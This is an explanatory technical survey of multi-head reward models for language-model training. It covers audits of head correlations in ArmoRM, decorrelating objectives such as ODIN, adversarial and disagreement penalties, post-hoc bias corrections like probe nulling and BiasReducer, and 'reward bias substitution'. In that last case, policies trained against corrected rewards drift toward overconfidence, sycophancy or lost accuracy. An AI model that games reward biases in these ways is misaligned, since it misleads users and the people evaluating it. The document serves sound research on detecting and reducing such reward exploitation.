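Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model judges this way in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They made small edits to seven aspects of meaning, such as how broad or firm a claim is, and five kinds of edit that changed only style. Human annotators decided which way each edit of meaning should move the verdict. With thresholds set so that style edits rarely changed a verdict, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring style and only 0.319 for responding to meaning. The judges usually responded when a claim became broader, but often didn't when it became firmer.

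The style edits are also a necessary control for reward heads, because a head might react to any edit. But they are not enough on their own, because a head that always gives the same score would pass.

Selecting pairs from existing ratings takes less work than writing new ones. The developer could pair responses to the same prompt whose ratings differ by at least two points in correctness and not at all in clarity. But if rating error accounts for most of the variance in the difference between the two attributes, many of these pairs will result from rating mistakes. A second group of raters should therefore rate each pair, and the developer should keep only those on which the groups agree. Chen and colleagues set a minimum agreement of 0.75 before collecting their data.

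Targeted pairs test whether the heads can separate two attributes, but not how their scores correlate on ordinary responses, where polish or length may vary much more than in a set of careful edits. Two heads can therefore pass this test and still give a policy nearly identical rewards.

### What is known about ArmoRM's heads

ArmoRM suits such an audit because it has 19 named heads and is publicly available. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the model, describes two stages of training. The heads first learn ratings for separate objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A gating network then learns to weight the heads according to the prompt. The combined score did very well on RewardBench, but that result is weak evidence about any one head.

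While using ArmoRM to evaluate policies, Tsoi and Dönmez measured seven of its 171 cross-head correlations, all with helpfulness. They used a language model trained on the relevant dataset to generate one response to each of 400 prompts, then scored the responses with ArmoRM and correlated the scores. The label correlations come from the datasets' own ratings.

| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Dataset | Label correlation | Correlation of ArmoRM scores |
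|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.853 | 0.981 |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.635 | 0.911 |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.236 | 0.095 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 0.256 | −0.162 |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.635 | 0.854 |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.698 | 0.879 |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.615 | 0.810 |

In five of the seven cases, the scores correlate more strongly than the labels do, which is the pattern of correlated readouts. The difference between standardised helpfulness and correctness accounts for 7% of the combined variance in the labels but only 1% in ArmoRM's scores. Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. For coherence, the 95% interval for the score correlation is about 0.89 to 0.93.

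Noisy labels might explain some of these gaps. For correctness, an average reliability of 0.87 would be enough to lower a true correlation of 0.981 to the 0.853 in the HelpSteer labels. HelpSteer's single ratings are probably less reliable than that, given agreement of about 0.79 in HelpSteer2, so noise may explain the whole gap. The reliability would have to be about 0.70 to explain the gap for coherence and about 0.74 for honesty. Neither is implausible, although any halo effect in the ratings would counteract the noise by raising the label correlation.

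The comparison also breaks one of the rules above, because the labels and the scores are for different responses. Tsoi and Dönmez were not auditing the heads and had no ratings for the 400 generated responses, so the ground-truth correlations for those responses are missing. Each prompt also had only one response, so the score correlations mix differences between answers with differences between questions.

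Another result in the same paper suggests that the heads share a feature. The policies that Tsoi and Dönmez trained on UltraFeedback wrote long, repetitive answers. When the researchers regenerated the answers with a repetition penalty, the average length fell by more than half, and ArmoRM's scores rose by nearly the same amount on both attributes in each pair, for example by 0.145 for helpfulness and 0.147 for honesty. On HelpSteer, similar reductions in length and repetition changed no score by more than 0.036. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that the new answers may also have been better, so a shared feature that lowers scores for repetition is only one explanation.

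Two scores can also correlate highly on one set of responses and still move in opposite directions when the policy changes. Helpfulness and truthfulness correlated at 0.81 on the original model's responses, but after training with most of the weight on truthfulness, the average helpfulness score rose from 0.430 to 0.463 while truthfulness fell from 0.602 to 0.507. These two ArmoRM heads are therefore not identical.

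A fuller audit could use the human ratings in HelpSteer2, whose five attributes match five of ArmoRM's heads. Ratings from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback would not count as held out, because ArmoRM's training data included both datasets. The auditor would need several responses per prompt and the model's 19 raw scores for each response. According to the model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, the model transforms these scores before it weights them, mainly to reduce a bias towards long answers. The transformed scores are mixtures of the raw ones, so only the raw scores can show what each head has learned.

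## Training objectives that push heads apart

Suppose an audit finds that the correctness and clarity heads correlate more strongly than their labels do. The developer can train the heads again with a decorrelating objective, which adds a penalty on similarity to the usual losses:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + γD

Here D measures how similar the heads are, and γ sets how strong the penalty is. The other option is to correct the scores after training. Researchers developed most of these methods either to remove an unwanted influence such as length or to diversify an ensemble whose members share one set of labels. Correctness and clarity are a harder case, because the developer wants both scores and the two attributes are themselves correlated.

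### Penalties on weights and on scores

The simplest penalty is D = |w₁ · w₂|, which is zero when the weight vectors are orthogonal. Orthogonal weights do not guarantee uncorrelated scores, as the example with polish showed, and if the backbone is trained too, the penalty may not change the scores. For any invertible matrix M, every score stays the same if the backbone outputs Mh(x) instead of h(x) and each head uses (Mᵀ)⁻¹wₖ instead of wₖ. Unless w₁ and w₂ lie on one line, some choice of M makes the new weight vectors orthogonal, so training can bring D to zero without changing any score.

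A penalty on the scores themselves, such as D = |Corr(s₁, s₂)| within each batch, avoids this problem but needs large batches. Even when two heads' scores are uncorrelated overall, their absolute correlation within a batch averages about 0.07 for 128 responses and 0.2 for 16, so in small batches much of the penalty would come from chance correlations.

### ODIN: a quality head and a length head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used penalties of both kinds to reduce length bias. Their reward model has two linear heads on one trained backbone, one for quality (s_Q) and one for length (s_L). Human comparisons train the sum of the two scores:

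L_rank = average of −log σ(s_Q(x⁺) + s_L(x⁺) − s_Q(x⁻) − s_L(x⁻))

This loss alone would leave the split between the heads arbitrary, because only the sum matters. A second term ties one head to length and the other away from it. If n is the number of tokens in a response, then

L_len = |Corr(s_Q, n)| − Corr(s_L, n)

The lowest possible value is −1, when the length score rises exactly in line with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. The third term is the orthogonality penalty:

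L_orth = |w_Q · w_L|

The full loss is

L = L_rank + λ_L(L_len on preferred responses + L_len on rejected responses) + λ_O L_orth

with λ_L = λ_O = 1. A quality head with zero weights would satisfy both penalties, so the model normalises the weight vectors to rule that out. After training, the developer discards the length head, and the policy learns from s_Q alone. The idea is that the length head absorbs whatever part of the human preferences length can explain.

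Chen, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality head. The quality head's accuracy on held-out comparisons was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

The accuracies on two kinds of pair are less impressive.

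| Reward model | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, without L_orth | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, with L_orth | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter response, the quality head still did worse than chance. These figures imply that the head chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer one in about 66%, so the head removed less than half of the ordinary model's excess preference for longer responses. One likely reason is that L_len compares responses to different prompts. A head can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

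Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms and compared the best ones at each average length, so that a policy could not win by writing more. According to GPT-4's judgements on 300 prompts, the quality head produced better policies than the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary model's policies had more tuning and could use a length penalty. Eight college students who compared policies of similar length also preferred those trained with *ODIN*. The study tracked length but no other superficial feature, such as confidence.

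### What zero correlation costs

A score with length removed can usually still correlate highly with the true labels. If a feature has correlation r with the true labels, a score uncorrelated with that feature can have a correlation of at most √(1 − r²) with them. With verbosity as the feature and helpfulness as the label, this limit is 0.97 in HelpSteer and above 0.99 in HelpSteer2.

With correctness and clarity, the same approach is expensive. Treat the labels as vectors again. At a correlation of 0.8 they are 36.9° apart, while uncorrelated heads must be 90° apart. If the heads share the extra 53.1° equally, each is 26.6° from its own labels, and its ground-truth correlation is cos 26.6° ≈ 0.89. For any label correlation Y, the limit is

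√((1 + √(1 − Y²))/2)

The heads can also share the cost unequally. If one head reproduces its labels perfectly, the other is limited to √(1 − Y²).

| Label correlation | Limit for two equally good heads | Limit for one head if the other is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The last row is the label correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

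Making heads uncorrelated can distort individual scores. The best pair of uncorrelated heads for correctness and clarity gives the sum and the difference of the labels equal variance, although the sum's actual variance is nine times as large. Suppose one explanation of the metal spoon has a standardised rating of 1 on both attributes, while the accurate but muddled one has 1 for correctness and −1 for clarity. The correctness head scores the first 0.75 and the second 2.24, even though they are equally correct, because low clarity raises the correctness score.

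An equally weighted reward would not reveal this distortion. The sum of the two uncorrelated scores is proportional to the sum of the labels, so it ranks all responses just as the sum of two perfect heads would. The distortion appears when a user reads the scores separately or changes the weights.

A better target is the label correlation:

D = (Corr(s₁, s₂) − Corr(y₁, y₂))²

As in an audit, the developer should compute both correlations on the same responses and correct the label correlation for rating noise. Perfect heads have D = 0, so this penalty does not force them away from their labels.

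Even so, reaching the target does not prove that the heads have improved. If two heads correlate at 0.95, adding a small amount of an irrelevant feature, such as the number of commas, to one score and subtracting the same amount from the other can lower their correlation to 0.8. This happens when the added term has 8% of the variance of the original scores. Each head's correlation with the ground truth falls by only 4%, but the difference between the heads now depends largely on commas.

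With a frozen backbone, the heads can also lower their correlation without separating the attributes any better. In the earlier example, multiplying the predicted difference s₁ − s₂ by 1.5 lowers the cross-head correlation from 0.91 to 0.8. Each head's correlation with its ground truth barely changes, and s₁ − s₂ still correlates at only 0.63 with y₁ − y₂, because rescaling adds no information. If the backbone is trained too, the penalty might lead to features that separate the attributes better, but it might also reward noise. The difference test on held-out responses can distinguish these two outcomes.

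### An adversary on the shared representation

An adversarial objective penalises information in the shared representation instead of similarity between scores. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict some factor from the representation, while the backbone learns to make that prediction fail.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, applied this to a model with one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the original dataset, people judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A head can therefore learn to rely on the type of prompt. The training objective is

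min over the reward model, max over the adversary, of L_R − λL_adv

where L_R is the Bradley–Terry loss and L_adv is the adversary's error when it predicts which attribute the judge was rating. That attribute serves as a stand-in for the type of prompt, which the model does not see as a label. The language model stayed frozen, and the shared representation came from a small trained network on top of it.

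Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used extra AI-generated labels to vary how often the type of prompt matched the attribute. The table gives accuracy on test examples where they did not match, such as harmlessness judgements on ordinary requests.

| Training examples that match | One network, attribute as input | Two heads | Two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
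| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most when mismatched examples were rare. When there were none, it did not help, because the data contained no information about how either attribute should apply to the other type of prompt.

This method is suited to removing a factor that no head needs. An adversary that removed clarity from the shared representation would stop the correctness head from using clarity, but the clarity head would also lose the information it needs.

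Another experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggests that changing the data, instead of the loss, could help. They trained single-head models on UltraFeedback comparisons in which the preference depended on truthfulness and instruction-following, and selected pairs to vary the correlation between the two attributes, which is 0.63 in the whole dataset. On test pairs where the attributes conflicted, accuracy was 64.5% with a training correlation of 0, 59.7% with 0.6 and 57.8% with 0.9. Accuracy on pairs like the training data hardly changed, from 69.3% to 67.6%. Adding pairs where correctness and clarity conflict would help heads for those attributes in the same way, without limiting how well either head can match its labels.

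### Disagreement on unlabelled responses

If the correct response is also the more polished one in every comparison, the labels cannot show which of these two explanations a head should follow. DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, trains several heads on the same labels and asks them to differ on unlabelled data where the explanations come apart. DivDis was designed for classifiers, but each head of a reward model can be treated as a classifier that chooses between two responses. If a₁ and a₂ are the choices of two heads, the penalty is their mutual information on the unlabelled pairs:

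D = Σ p(a₁, a₂) log [p(a₁, a₂) / (p(a₁)p(a₂))]

D is zero when the heads' choices are independent. It is equally high whether the heads always agree or always disagree, so training cannot lower it by reversing one head. A head that always made the same choice would also bring D to zero, so a further term keeps each head's overall share of choices realistic. A few new labels then show which head to keep.

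This works well if only one of the explanations is right. For correctness and clarity, forcing the heads to be independent makes them less accurate, as forcing zero correlation does. With a label correlation of 0.8, the two correct choices agree on about 80% of random pairs, while independent heads with balanced choices agree on 50%. At least one head must be wrong on about 30% of pairs, so the heads' average accuracy cannot exceed about 85%.

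Some pressure to disagree is easier to justify in an uncertainty ensemble, where the heads share one set of labels. *Gramian Attention Heads are Strong yet Efficient Vision Learners* (Ryu, Han and Lim, 2023) adds such a term to image classifiers with several heads, rewarding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the heads' average prediction and each head's own prediction. The error rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 18.9% to 16.9%. On the larger ImageNet, with five heads, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points for one backbone and 0.5 for another. These heads were more complex than the linear heads of most reward models.

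For ensembles of adapters, Zhai and colleagues use the term mentioned earlier, which favours diversity by rewarding a large nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For example, if a matrix has two rows of length 1 whose cosine is c, its singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), which add up to 1.41 if the rows are identical and 2 if they are orthogonal. The norm also grows if the matrices get larger, so the training must limit their size. Like a penalty on head weights, the term compares parameters, and different parameters can still give similar scores.

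### Orthogonal directions by construction

Decomposed Reward Models need no penalty to keep heads apart. They compute the difference h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) for many comparisons, then use principal component analysis to find orthogonal directions in decreasing order of variance. Each direction becomes the weight vector of one head. The heads' score differences are also uncorrelated over those comparisons, which orthogonal weights alone would not guarantee.

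However, the heads have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one measures or fit weights for them from a user's choices. If the representation consisted only of the correctness and clarity labels, the first component would be their sum and explain 90% of the variance, and the second would be their difference. Neither component measures correctness alone, but a user could recover a correctness score by combining them.

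### Corrections after training

Subtraction is the cheapest correction. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of its verbosity score from each of the other scores:

sₖ′ = sₖ − cₖ s_verbosity

Its developers chose each cₖ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, cₖ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. The correction is exact only for responses like those in the reference data, and its quality depends on how well the verbosity head measures verbosity.

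Probe nulling removes a direction from the representation instead. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues took two groups of responses, such as long and concise correct answers to the same questions, and computed the difference between their average hidden vectors. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the probe p. The corrected vector is

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

and α = 1 removes the direction completely. With one linear head, this is the same as replacing w with w − α(w · p)p. With several heads, the two differ, because nulling h affects every head, while editing w affects only one. If p also contained some clarity, a developer could null it for correctness alone.

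Fein and colleagues tested the length probe with best-of-64 sampling on five reward models. The average absolute correlation between reward and length, measured within each prompt, fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-adjusted response quality improved for four of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A probe for agreement with the user could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm, probably because the same direction also carries useful information.

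Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the weights of the reward head. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference between hidden vectors with a small number of active coordinates. Extra training signals tie particular coordinates to attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. If z is the coordinate for one attribute, they compute c = Cov(h, z) and replace the head's weights with

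w′ = w − λ (w · c / c · c) c

The covariance between the score w · h and the attribute z is w · c. Setting λ = 1 therefore makes the score uncorrelated with z on the data used to compute c. In practice, BiasReducer chooses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on a validation set by more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, it then selects which edits to apply, using the responses and their scores but no preference labels.

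The table gives average accuracy over five reward models with several edits combined. The retrained models used a method called RRM.

| Test | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard category | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict brings the models only to about chance. That test contains pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference, so a model would tend to improve just by relying less on style.

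Liu and colleagues removed the direction that the autoencoder used to reconstruct an attribute. This made the weights orthogonal to a direction that represents the attribute, but a single edit raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of the three tests. Removing the covariance direction, which reduces the correlation between the scores and the attribute, raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

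### Reward bias substitution

Each of these corrections could achieve its aim and still produce a worse policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can shift optimisation onto another that is correlated with it.

The argument starts from what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces in the ideal case. If π₀ is the starting policy, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

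π₀(response) × exp(R/β)

Suppose the reward gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, and β = 1. In the starting policy's responses, both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation c. Training then raises the average of each feature by 1 + c. If a correction removes length from the reward, training changes average length by c and raises average confidence by 1. The table shows three starting policies.

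| Correlation of length and confidence | Change in length, before → after correction | Change in confidence, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

The correction does not change the weight on confidence. In the first row, however, the old reward for length had limited confidence, because longer answers tended to be less confident. Removing that reward makes the policy twice as overconfident. In the third row, the same correction makes the policy less overconfident.

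A developer who tests the reward model on a fixed set of responses, the audit set, would get the same results in all three cases, because neither the reward model nor the audit set has changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which every possible score on the audit set is the same, even if the audit includes the true quality of each response. Yet the same correction leads to four different outcomes:

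- True quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes (success).
- True quality rises but another unwanted feature changes too.
- True quality does not rise and another unwanted feature changes (bias substitution).
- True quality falls although no other unwanted feature changes (overcorrection).

The theorem shows that an audit can fail in this way, but not how often. The definition is also strict in counting any change in another unwanted feature against the correction, including the fall in confidence in the third row.

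### Evidence for substitution

Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

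It is less certain that a shift towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy directly, and confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty was also fixed rather than matched to the reward model's measured dependence on length, so it may have overcorrected.

A second experiment tested a published method that fits a curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts that curve from the reward. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation with length on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. Within prompts, four of the models ended with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the original correlation. This resembles *ODIN*, where the correlation was near zero across prompts but there was still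 a preference for length within them. With best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

Unwanted features are also correlated in ordinary responses. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who described a personal conflict in which they were at fault. The answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others. A reward that favours short answers could therefore also favour sycophantic ones.

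Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve tested policies and found that quality improved, but did not measure the other features that might have changed.

### Testing the policy as well as the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues propose optimising against the reward before and after the correction and comparing the results. A short reinforcement learning run or best-of-n sampling is enough. They recommend at least two starting policies from different model families, since the outcome can depend on the starting policy. For each policy, the developer should report the changes in true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy.

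They prove that this comparison can distinguish the four outcomes. The proof is short because the comparison measures exactly the quantities that define the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality. It is also hard to list the unwanted features beforehand, and a clean result means only that none of the listed features changed.

The developer should also compare the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, because subtracting a feature often reduces it. Halving every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, so it weakens optimisation but leaves all rankings and correlations unchanged. The new policy may therefore write shorter answers simply because training has moved it less far from its starting point. Scaling the corrected rewards back to their original standard deviation rules out this explanation.

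BiasReducer, published a few months later, meets some of these requirements. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies from different families, each against an original Mistral reward model and an edited version. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Average words | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 331 | 0.08 |
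| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 285 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 318 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 291 | 0.03 |

Length and sycophancy fell together, which is some evidence against substitution between them. But the comparison does not include confidence, the feature that rose in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, and the judge may share some of the reward model's biases.

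For correctness and clarity heads, the developer would train two policies, one using a reward model trained with the decorrelating objective and one using a reward model trained without it, with the same weights on the two heads. New raters would then score both policies' responses for correctness and clarity. If the objective has worked, s₁ − s₂ should predict y₁ − y₂ better on these responses too, and neither correctness nor clarity should have got worse.
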